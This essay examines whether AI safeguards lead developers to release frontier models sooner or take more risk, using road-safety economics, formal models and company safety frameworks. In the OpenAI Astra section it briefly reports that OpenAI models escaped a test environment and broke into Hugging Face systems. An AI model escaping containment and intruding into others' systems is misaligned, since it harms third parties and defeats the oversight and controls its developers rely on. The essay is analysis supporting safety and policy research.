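# Do AI safeguards speed up frontier model releases? The evidence for and against

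## What does it mean for safety work to speed up a release?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable when they are released. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build them and usually add safeguards before selling them. Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a released model can do: training it to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers (separate programs that read requests and answers and block some of them), monitoring how customers use it, and limiting who gets access.

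Suppose a company holds back a new model because it would be of real help to criminals breaking into computer networks. Its safety team then builds a better misuse filter that stops nearly all such requests, and the company puts the model on sale. A criminal can do less damage with the filtered model than with the unfiltered one, but many people now have access to a model that would otherwise have stayed inside the company. An estimate of how much safety the filter added has to include both effects. The public release of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, may be a real case of this.

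Offsetting, or risk compensation, means using a gain in safety to take more risk, which cancels part or all of the gain. Safety-funded acceleration is offsetting in AI releases, where a developer releases a model earlier, or releases a more capable one, because safeguards made it willing to do so. The general idea is much older than frontier models, and researchers have tested it most thoroughly on cars.

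### Peltzman's study of car safety

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made several safety devices compulsory in new cars. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) lists seat belts for everyone in the car, padding on the instrument panel, dual brakes, a windshield that is harder to break through, and a steering column that absorbs some of the force of a crash. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be 20 percent higher without such devices. Those studies assumed that people would drive the new cars the same way they had driven the old ones.

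The economist Sam Peltzman tested that assumption in a 1975 paper. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalled asking a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules, so that they could compare it with the actual rate. The assistant found no benefit. Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset the gain almost completely. Data over time suggested that the devices had saved some people inside cars, but that pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents had increased. Comparisons across places at a single date did not show that pattern.

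Peltzman's explanation was that drivers want what the paper called "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and the like, and can get more of it only by giving up some safety. A safer car lowers the price. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of an economics textbook, works this through with deliberately exaggerated numbers. A driver who runs a 50 percent risk of an accident gets a car that is twice as safe. An engineer, holding the style of driving fixed, expects the risk to fall to 25 percent. The driver in the example weighs speed against danger afresh, drives twice as intensively, and ends up back at 50 percent. With other preferences the answer would be different, so theory alone can't settle how much of a gain people give back. (Economists have since built similar models of AI developers, in some of which the offset is larger than the gain.)

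The main criticism of Peltzman's method concerns his estimate of what would have happened without the rules. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, re-examined the major study behind the claim that the standards had saved nobody, and showed that its results changed considerably under reasonable changes to the statistical model. Their own analysis credited the standards with saving tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, had already criticised Peltzman for combining death rates that should have been separated, such as those for cars and motorcycles, and for using poor proxies for some important factors. Peltzman later called the study "primitive" and told Chicago Booth Review that an undergraduate who handed it in today would have to redo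 it, but added that the critics accept the basic theory and argue only about the size of the response. This slightly overstates their agreement, since Robertson also rejected the theory of driver behaviour.

Later estimates mostly point to a small or partial offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset, but the engineering gains appeared to be much larger. The results in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (Keeler, 1993) are more favorable to Peltzman's view. Across more than 2,600 US counties in 1970 and 1980, Keeler found no significant effect of the device rules on deaths. He took this as some support for the idea that drivers had used part of the added safety to travel faster, though failing to detect a benefit is weak evidence for that.

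A cleaner test looks at deaths among people who don't wear seat belts. If belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die as belt use rises. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, compared US states that passed belt laws in different years between 1984 and 1997, which let them separate the laws' effects from national trends. They found fewer deaths inside cars and no significant change outside them. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019 and found much the same, although a few versions of their analysis showed more deaths among people outside cars. Cohen and Einav also estimated that wider belt use would save far fewer lives than the government had calculated. A safety measure can therefore fall short of its forecast without any sign that people are taking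 more risk, so a shortfall alone is poor evidence of offsetting.

Brakes are a different story. In Munich, researchers assigned taxi drivers at random to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. The brakes led to fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no net change in the total. The extra crashes were milder than the ones the brakes prevented, so the brakes probably still reduced harm, by less than the engineers had expected. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter that collects this and some two dozen other cases, offers a simple way to keep score:

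actual change in safety = (1 + *f*) × change expected if nobody alters their behaviour

If *f* is 0, people behave as before and the safety measure delivers its full gain. Between 0 and −1, they give back part of that gain. At −1 they give back all of it, and below −1 the measure leaves things worse. The cases in the chapter cover the whole range, including some where safety improved by more than expected. As a rough pattern, drivers respond to changes they can feel, such as better brakes or tyres. They respond little, if at all, to changes that only make a crash less severe, and there is no known response to changes they can't see.

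A misuse filter looks more like brakes than a seat belt, because it changes how often trouble occurs and the developer measures its performance before deciding what to sell. If developers follow the same pattern as drivers, we would expect them to respond to the filter to some degree. The analogy is loose because a handful of companies with written policies may not behave like millions of motorists. AI also has no data comparable to the national count of road deaths, which economists have used to debate *f* for fifty years.

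### The stages of a release

The developer of a frontier model trains it on a huge body of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions but refuse some of them. Staff may start using the model internally, for coding or research, long before any customer sees it. Safety testing overlaps with both training and internal use. The developer's own teams check whether the model could help with, say, a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and external evaluators (such as METR, Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute) may test it as well. The testing window is the time these evaluators have with the model before its release. A quoted figure may refer to access or to active testing, and the difference matters because an evaluator with three weeks of access may spend only a few days running tests.

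Some models then have a restricted release, only to selected users, before the public release. The developer also publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Not every model goes through every stage, and the order varies.

Safeguards can save time at some of these points but hardly any at others. They do little to shorten the main training run. Internal use can start sooner if the company trusts its monitoring to catch a model misbehaving on company systems. Testing can take less time if a filter seems to make some tests unnecessary. Safeguards probably save the most time in restricted release, because a company that limits access for fear of misuse no longer has that reason to do so once it trusts the filter. Publishing a system card late or with little detail also saves time, but it is hard to see how a safeguard would contribute to that.

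Saving time at one stage may not bring the launch forward, because the launch also depends on the other stages. Suppose a company finishes testing on April 1, has enough computing capacity to serve customers from May 1, and expects its filter to be ready on June 1. The model goes on sale in June because the filter is the binding constraint, the requirement that the company meets last. If a research advance makes the filter ready two months earlier, on April 1, the launch moves up by only one month, to May 1, because the company still has to wait for computing capacity. If that capacity were not available until July, the same advance would not change the launch date.

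### What a safety gain can buy

The most obvious way safety work can speed up a release is by making the same model available sooner. For example, a model might be released in March instead of June, with no change in its abilities, because a safety filter gave the company the confidence to launch or satisfied the company's own rules for launching. The added risk is three more months of public exposure to the model.

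A company can also use the gain from safety work to increase capability. It keeps the June date but sells a stronger model than it would otherwise have risked, or lets the model do more on its own, such as run code, spend money, or work for hours without a person checking. Launch dates don't show this effect. The safety work may also reduce different risks from the ones the company adds. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous questions from users does little to prevent mistakes by a model that acts by itself.

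The company could instead test less, running two weeks of tests rather than the planned six because it trusts its filter to catch whatever the tests miss. Economists might prefer to call this crowding out, because the company is cutting its own safety effort rather than selling something more dangerous, but the public bears more risk either way. This may be the worst of the trade-offs, because testing is how the company would learn that the filter is weaker than it thinks.

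A single release can involve all of these at once, which makes the total hard to add up.

### Haste

A safeguard has not sped up a release if the company would have released the same model without it, on the same date and after the same checks. For example, a company that cuts its testing from six weeks to two because a rival has just launched is taking more risk, but not because a safeguard has made the model safer. It would have made the same cut with a worse filter or none. Cheaper computing, a better training method or impatient investors can also bring a release forward without any safeguard.

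Some safety research also speeds up releases by improving the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models both better behaved and more useful. A company that ships sooner because this method gave it a better product has gained speed from safety work. This isn't offsetting, because the company didn't ship sooner by feeling safe enough to take a risk it would otherwise have refused.

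However, rivalry and offsetting can occur together, and competition may well make offsetting stronger. The Fraser Institute cites a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. After NASCAR made a head-and-neck restraint compulsory, serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared and the number of accidents per race went up. Racing drivers have a lot to gain from going slightly faster, so they have a reason to use added safety to take more risks. An AI company in a close race may be in a similar position, with a rival giving it a reason to hurry and a safety filter removing its reason to wait. In that case, removing either the rival or the filter would delay the release. So even if a company was under competitive pressure, its safeguards may also have sped up the release.

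### Why an earlier release can still be the safer one

Suppose a model without a filter would go on sale at the start of June and do 10 units of harm a month, or 70 by the end of December. A filter cuts the harm to 2 units a month, which reassures the company enough to launch at the start of March instead. The model then does 20 units of harm over ten months. With the filter and a June launch, it would have done 14, so the early launch cancelled 6 of the 56 units of harm that the filter could have prevented (*f* is about −0.1). Safety work sped up the release, but the public still suffered far less harm than the 70 units expected without the filter. The result would be different if the company had taken the filter as a reason to sell a much stronger model that did 12 units of harm a month even with the filter on. That model would do 120 units of harm from March to December, more than the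 original model would have done without a filter.

The case is harder when a company would otherwise have kept its model in house. Releasing the model then adds some direct risk, however good the filter. Similarly, if aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first machines, fewer people would die in crashes because almost nobody would fly, but hardly anyone would give up modern air travel to prevent those deaths. The argument for releasing such a model has to rest mainly on what its users gain.

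Those gains can be large, as Peltzman argued about medicines before he studied cars. A 1962 US law required drug makers to prove that a new drug worked, where previously the regulator could block a drug only on grounds of safety. Peltzman estimated that about 40 new drugs a year would have been approved if the earlier trend had continued, but only 16 were. In exchange, the share of ineffective drugs on the market fell from at most 10 percent to perhaps 5. According to *Unintended Consequences* in Chicago Booth Review, Peltzman held that the cost of the delay exceeded the benefit by orders of magnitude. The figure of 40 is again uncertain because it is an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. But waiting did harm patients who went without a useful drug, and delaying an AI model likewise harms people who would have put it to good use.

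A patient who takes a doubtful drug bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit, whereas an AI model can make it easier to attack people who never use it. Those people are like the pedestrians in Peltzman's study, who weren't protected by the safety features of the cars that hit them.

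## What would offsetting look like in the public record?

Offsetting is the gap between the day a company released a model and the day it would have released the same model with weaker safeguards, or a similar gap in capability or testing. The public record includes the actual release date and usually a system card, but nobody outside the company can look up the hypothetical date, so outsiders can't observe offsetting directly. They can only work out what evidence it should leave, and then ask whether something else would leave the same evidence.

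### A rule for release dates

The rule below is a formula that illustrates the idea of a binding constraint. Real companies weigh more factors than it includes.

release day = the latest of (model ready, safeguards ready, other conditions met)

Suppose a company has everything it needs to release a model on day 100 except safeguards, which won't be ready until day 160. If the company waits for the safeguards, and better safety work gets them ready by day 120, the release comes 40 days earlier. If the company would have launched on day 100 anyway, the safety work doesn't change the release date.

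If a company launches a model on day 120, outsiders see only the launch. They can't tell whether the company was waiting for safeguards or had them ready on day 90 and was waiting for servers. So a launch soon after a new safeguard is, by itself, weak evidence that the safeguard allowed the release. The evidence is stronger if the company had already finished the model and had said what it was waiting for.

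The rule also depends on the company's judgement of what counts as "ready". Suppose the company planned to wait for a filter that stops 99 percent of dangerous requests, but launches on day 120 with one that stops 90 percent. Lowering the standard this way is haste, but outsiders can mistake it for faster safety work. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how good the safeguard is as well as when the company finished it.

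### The offset share

The offset share is the part of a safety gain that a company gives back by taking more risk:

offset share = 1 − (H0 − H1) / (H0 − H1′)

H0 is the expected harm before the safeguard. H1′ is the harm with the safeguard if the company behaves as before, and H1 is the actual harm after the company changes its behaviour. Suppose a model would do 10 units of harm without a filter and 4 with it, a reduction of 6. The company responds to the filter by selling a more capable model, and the actual harm is 7, a reduction of only 3. The offset share is 1 − 3/6, or 50 percent. The offset share is the road-safety score *f* with its sign reversed, so a share above 100 percent means the safeguard left the public worse off.

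The formula isn't useful if the company would otherwise have kept the model in house. A filter prevents almost no public harm from a model that the public can't use, so H0 and H1′ are nearly equal and the formula divides by a number close to zero. If the company then releases the filtered model and it does 2 units of harm, the useful figure is the 2 units added.

The result also depends on the length of the period measured. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophy paper, compares some safety measures to a climber's chalk, which improves grip and so lets the climber get higher before falling. Similarly, a safeguard that postpones the first serious AI failure until systems are more powerful could make that failure worse. The argument works only if a failure will happen eventually and the safeguard only delays it. If so, harm could stay low for several years after a safeguard appears, and the offset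 could still turn out to be large.

Nobody can apply the formula to a real release, because H0 and H1′ describe things that didn't happen and nobody has measured even H1. Theory still gives some indication of when to expect a large offset.

### Trammell's model of a single developer

The simplest theory leaves out rivals. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, imagines that people outside a company do some amount of safety work, S, and that the company then chooses how capable an AI system to deploy, C. The system either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe. The chance that it is safe, which Trammell calls the probability of survival, is

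survival = exp(−C/S)

so more capability lowers it and more safety work raises it. If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets a benefit of C + k, where k is how much better it considers life without the AI than a catastrophe. It chooses C to make survival × (C + k) as large as possible.

A small increase in C raises the benefit at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer raises C until the two rates are equal, at C = S − k. If S is less than k, the developer sets C at zero and takes no risk.

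Now let k = 1. With S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1, and survival is 0.61. Suppose safety work doubles, to S = 4. Survival would rise to 0.78 if the developer stayed at C = 1, but the developer moves to C = 3, and survival falls to 0.47. If we measure harm as the probability of catastrophe, the offset share is about 178 percent.

Doubling S lets the developer have twice as much capability at the same level of risk, but in this example it takes three times as much, even though it fully understands the risk and dislikes catastrophe. It was cautious at first partly because it had something to lose, k, that didn't depend on AI. As the possible benefits of AI grow, k matters less by comparison. If k were 0, the developer would exactly double C when S doubled, and the probability of survival would stay at 0.37 however much safety work anyone did.

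However, costs and the available technology limit the capability a developer can usefully deploy at any one time. The table compares the choices of a developer with no limit to those of one that can't go above C = 3, with k = 1 in both cases.

| Safety work (S) | C chosen, no ceiling | Survival | C chosen, ceiling of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
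| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |

With the capability ceiling, safety work lowers survival until S reaches 4 and raises it after that. At S = 4 the developer is already deploying the most capable system it can, so it can't respond to further safety gains by deploying a more capable one. Survival doesn't return to its S = 2 level until safety work has tripled, to S = 6.

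Offsetting is strong only where fears about safety make a developer much more cautious than it would otherwise be. An airline would gain little from flying more recklessly even if crashes were no concern, so safer planes mostly mean fewer crashes. NASCAR drivers are at the other extreme, since they have much to gain from driving more recklessly and tend to take more risks when their cars are safer. Trammell also compares heroin with alcohol. Far fewer people use heroin, presumably because it is so dangerous, and it causes fewer deaths. If it became exactly as safe as alcohol, it might become more popular and kill more people than alcohol does now.

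The more extreme results depend on the survival formula and hold only if safety work helps a very capable system at least as much as a weaker one. A safeguard that works only on weaker systems gives the developer no reason to deploy a stronger one, and Trammell recommends looking for such safeguards. So when a company announces a new safeguard, a useful question is whether it would also work on the next, stronger model.

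Trammell expects that offsetting in practice will usually be partial, because developers often hit a ceiling and they take time to respond. Because of this delay, a safety technique published this year might affect a release next year, and comparing the months just before and after publication would miss that effect.

A developer may also overrate its safeguards. Suppose it thinks that twice as much safety work has been done as really has. With k = 1 and S = 2, it then chooses C = 3 instead of 1, and actual survival is 0.22 instead of 0.61. More safety work still lowers survival, as it does when the developer rates its safeguards correctly. One commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* sensibly concluded that when people overrate a safety measure, it is worth telling them how little it has achieved.

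### Is there any restraint to relax?

Another commenter doubted that the theory applies to AI, arguing that developers were not showing "meaningful restraint" in 2024 and perhaps never would. If everyone is already going as fast as possible, safety gains can't speed them up, and safety work is simply good. The commenter added that much safety research helps people agree on how dangerous a system is, rather than raising S. That agreement makes the most optimistic developer less likely to press ahead alone.

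Trammell mostly accepted the point about restraint at the time but thought there was a good chance this would change. Once developers can build systems that promise enormous benefits and pose large risks, they have more reason to hold back, so a safety gain can undo more of that restraint. Trammell also agreed that work which measures risk, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, differs from work that makes a system safer.

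Since then, company leaders have at least talked about restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Later that month, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, does not limit the speed of development. Neither the statements nor the accord proves that any company has slowed down.

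But the objection is mainly about the pace of AI development as a whole, and a company that trains its next model as fast as its chips allow may still keep the finished model in house, or limit it to selected users, until it trusts a filter. Trammell's condition then holds for the release but not for the training. If offsetting is happening, we should expect to find it first in models that companies finished and then held back.

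### What competition adds

Competition gives a developer another reason to trade a safety gain for performance. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore a model in which competing companies each choose how much safety to give up for performance. A safety breakthrough lets every company build a system as capable as before with less risk. Each can also use the breakthrough to build a more capable system and beat the others, and when they all do so, the whole safety gain can disappear.

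The result is different when companies are already so close to the limit of performance that going further would cost too much. They can't use a safety improvement to raise performance, so all of it goes into lowering risk. This is the same ceiling Trammell describes, but here competition pushes companies to it. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app, concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the limit. A small improvement is most likely to backfire among companies that are somewhat cautious.

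A safety breakthrough can even raise total risk, but only if it improves safety at every level of performance and the contest takes a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study two states racing for a military technology. They also find that risk compensation can shrink or reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer if the states are not already using them.

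Competition can also increase risk without any safety gain. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more companies race, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk of catastrophe rises. Past a certain number, companies keep racing even though they expect the outcome to be bad on balance. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

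No safeguard improves in that account, so any shorter testing and faster releases that result from it would be haste. A reader who saw only the releases could easily mistake this haste for offsetting.

Gan tries to quantify the effect of rivalry. In Gan's calculation, three competing developers take 18 months to complete the last stretch of AI development, from systems that automate coding to systems that outperform top human experts. If all three followed a common rule on research spending, it would take them 69 months. The 18-month figure comes from a scenario, and Gan set the strength of the rivalry so that the companies would choose that pace. The figures therefore illustrate how much rivalry could matter but don't measure its actual effect.

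Better safety work can also make rivals more willing to wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies are safe until either one's AI passes a steadily advancing safety threshold. A faster-moving threshold makes it easier for both to sustain a policy of keeping level with it. If they do, faster safety research speeds up AI without adding any risk. Releases would then speed up after each safety advance, which would look like offsetting to an outsider even though the offset share would be zero. However, in some cases racing remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

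### Five explanations and their traces

Road safety researchers could study how people drove as well as how many died. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, later studies found that drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely. For AI companies, the closest equivalents to following distance are release frequency, testing time, system cards, and outside groups' grades for their safety practices. Each of these can change for reasons other than offsetting.

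If offsetting is at work, a company that has been holding back a model should release it soon after a safeguard becomes ready, while companies whose safeguards haven't improved should show no such change. Testing should shrink most for the dangers that the new safeguard covers. For example, a better filter for questions about biological weapons gives a company little reason to cut its tests of whether a model sabotages code. System cards may well be detailed and published on time, because the company wants to explain why the safeguard makes the release acceptable. Ratings could even go up, since raters who give credit for strong safeguards won't necessarily deduct points for what the company does with them.

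If competition drives releases, their timing should follow rivals' releases instead. Launches should come close together, and companies that have fallen behind should cut the most corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the last prediction, since participants who were behind in a simulated race leaned more towards the unsafe option. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. They risked far less than a company does, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Company leaders have also indicated that rivals affect their choices. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying "I think so" when he was asked in January 2026 whether he would back a pause if every competitor paused too.

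Faster research would shorten the time between model releases at most companies, whether or not they had new safeguards or close rivals. Research can speed up because of better methods, AI systems that help with the work, or cheaper computing. Cheaper computing may also reduce safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy computing power and split it between safety and performance. When computing gets cheaper, the companies buy more of it, and overall safety falls if the difficulty of making systems safe rises fast enough with their capability. So if releases speed up and safety falls, that doesn't show that safeguards caused either change.

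The last two explanations mostly concern how releases are counted. A company that used to release two models a year, each a large improvement, might switch to four that are each half as large. It would then release twice as often while its technology improved at the same rate. Two weeks of testing for each small release would add up to eight weeks a year, the same as four weeks for each large one. If three companies release three models a year each and three more join at the same pace, the industry goes from nine releases a year to eighteen without any company speeding up. New entrants may also publish less and test less, which would lower the industry average even if the established companies changed nothing.

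These explanations can be true together, because more companies also mean more competition, as in the paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The table lists what each one predicts on its own. Most entries are inferences from the reasoning above, and no study has tested them together.

| Explanation | Release cadence | Testing windows | System cards | Outside ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsetting | Models held back come out soon after a safeguard is ready; little change where safeguards haven't improved | Shorter mainly for dangers the new safeguard covers | Often on time, with the safeguard given as a reason for release | Steady or rising if they reward safeguards; falling if they also count cuts in testing |
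| Competition | Launches bunch around rivals' launches | Shorter across the board, most of all at companies that have fallen behind | Late or thin when a launch is rushed | Falling, especially at companies that have fallen behind |
| Faster research | Shorter gaps at most companies, with or without new safeguards | Unchanged if testing speeds up too; otherwise under pressure everywhere | Unchanged, or late if the writing can't keep up | No clear change |
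| Smaller steps per release | More releases, each a smaller improvement; same progress per year | Shorter per release, but similar in total over a year | Shorter, with references back to earlier cards | No clear change |
| More companies | More releases across the industry; same pace at each company | Unchanged at established companies; the average falls if newcomers test less | Unchanged at established companies; the average falls if newcomers publish less | Average may fall; established companies keep their grades |

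## Do company safety rules hold a release back until safeguards are ready?

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. It usually centers on an if-then rule, under which the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches a stated capability. Trammell's theory predicts offsetting only where a developer holds back for fear of harm. A company that follows an if-then rule holds back for this reason, and its written rule states which safeguards would allow the release. If unfinished safeguards are what is delaying a release, finishing them sooner brings it forward.

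### How an if-then rule works

Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that applied to Claude Opus 4, has several capability thresholds. One is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches this threshold needs a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The ASL-3 deployment standard requires safeguards against misuse that withstand persistent attempts to get dangerous help from the model. The security standard requires protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

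Anthropic's staff first test whether the model is well below the threshold. If they can't show that it is, the company must treat the model as having crossed it. Staff then write a report arguing that the safeguards meet the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision and share it with the board before going ahead.

When it is unclear whether a model has reached the threshold, the company treats it as if it has, so better tests can speed up a release, just as better filters can. A test that convincingly showed that the model was below the threshold would remove the need for ASL-3.

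OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. A group of senior safety staff reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. An earlier version tied release to safeguards even more clearly. OpenAI scored the risk that remained after safeguards and allowed itself to deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower, so better safeguards could make a model eligible for release.

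Anthropic hoped its rule would lead staff to treat safeguards as "requirements for launching" new models and so build them faster, and it credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers. This counts in favor of if-then rules. They allow a safety gain to bring a launch forward, but they also give a company eager to launch a reason to pay for the safety work.

The rules leave some room to launch before the full safeguards are ready. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance but took less time to build, such as blocking some answers or passing risky subjects to a weaker model. The rules also apply only to the dangers they name. For cyberattacks, Anthropic promised testing and further study in the 2025 policy but did not make any safeguard a condition of release.

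### ASL-3 and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic announced the first use of ASL-3 on May 22, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). It applied the protections to Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model.

The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers that blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons in real time. Anthropic added slower monitoring to catch what the classifiers missed, and paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its safeguards. Once a jailbreak was found, Anthropic planned to fix it within days or weeks. To prevent theft of the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls. These included limits on how fast data could leave its systems, since the weights of a large model take a long time to copy.

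Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution that it might later remove. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers found its behaviour different in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older ASL-2 protections.

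ASL-3 was a precaution for Opus 4, but Anthropic's policy required it before release. Nobody had established that the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic could not show that it was far enough below, so the company had to treat it as if it had crossed.

Having the safeguards ready may also have saved time on testing. Anthropic noted that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to work out whether the model has crossed it, and the company was still working this out for Opus 4 at launch. Because ASL-3 was in place, it could launch first and finish the assessment later, when it would otherwise have had to complete the assessment, find an interim measure or wait. For this danger, the choice was cautious because the company treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

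There is no public evidence that the launch date moved. In its announcement, Anthropic did not give an earlier planned date or describe the launch as waiting for safeguards. The company had also started work on the safeguards early, which made them less likely to be the last thing to finish. In October 2024 it wrote that its teams were already building the ASL-3 safeguards, and after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet it decided to apply them to its next most advanced model whether or not the model turned out to need them.

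However, Anthropic narrowed the security standard on May 14, eight days before the launch. The version history on its website shows that the standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that a weapons disaster would probably involve many people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak is more likely than a theft to lead to such use, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This may be correct. But if the company still fell short of the old standard in mid-May, then loosening the rule helped allow the launch without improving any safeguard. The timing alone can't show whether that happened.

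Whether the classifiers sped up the release of Opus 4 also depends on the comparison. If Anthropic had kept its rule but had no classifiers, it would probably have launched later or blocked many more answers. Without either the rule or the classifiers, it could have launched on the same day or sooner. The first comparison is the right one for offsetting, because it changes only the safeguard, not the company's caution. Under that comparison, the classifiers may well have sped up the release, by an unknown amount.

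### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's Astra is a clearer case of a company holding a model back. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model, and that it was pausing some work and slowing the model down (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as perhaps the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk.

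On August 18, OpenAI announced new safety practices, including monitoring that adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned to release it broadly soon, with its strongest cyber abilities limited at first to trusted testers, Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

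OpenAI had said what it was waiting for, built more safeguards, and then moved towards release within four weeks of announcing the slowdown. We would expect this if a lack of safeguards was what was holding the release back, and it suggests that Astra would have come out sooner if the same monitoring had been ready in July. We can't tell how much sooner without the original launch date.

The framework may not have been the only reason for the delay. Earlier in the summer, other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while it decided what to do with Astra, on the grounds that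 most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Because OpenAI could change the framework during the decision, it was less tightly bound by the rules than their wording suggests.

### How the rules loosened

Anthropic made the largest documented change. Its original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from February 24, separates two sets of safeguards. Anthropic plans to build the first set whatever its rivals do. The second, more demanding set is what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need to keep catastrophic risk low, and the company no longer commits to putting it in place alone.

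Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is if it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither promise would apply in a close race against a competitor with weak safety measures, when the pressure to hurry is greatest.

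In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, the company states that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This does not oblige it to pause.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the February change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. Governments had been slow to act. One company might also be unable to build some of the protections that later models would need, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently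 not possible". It added that if a careful developer paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe.

The possibility that some safeguards are impossible matters most for release dates, because a company that keeps its rule could then never release the model. Anthropic expected that it might reach this position and restructured its policy first. The change removed the possibility of a very long delay under the old rule, without any improvement in safeguards.

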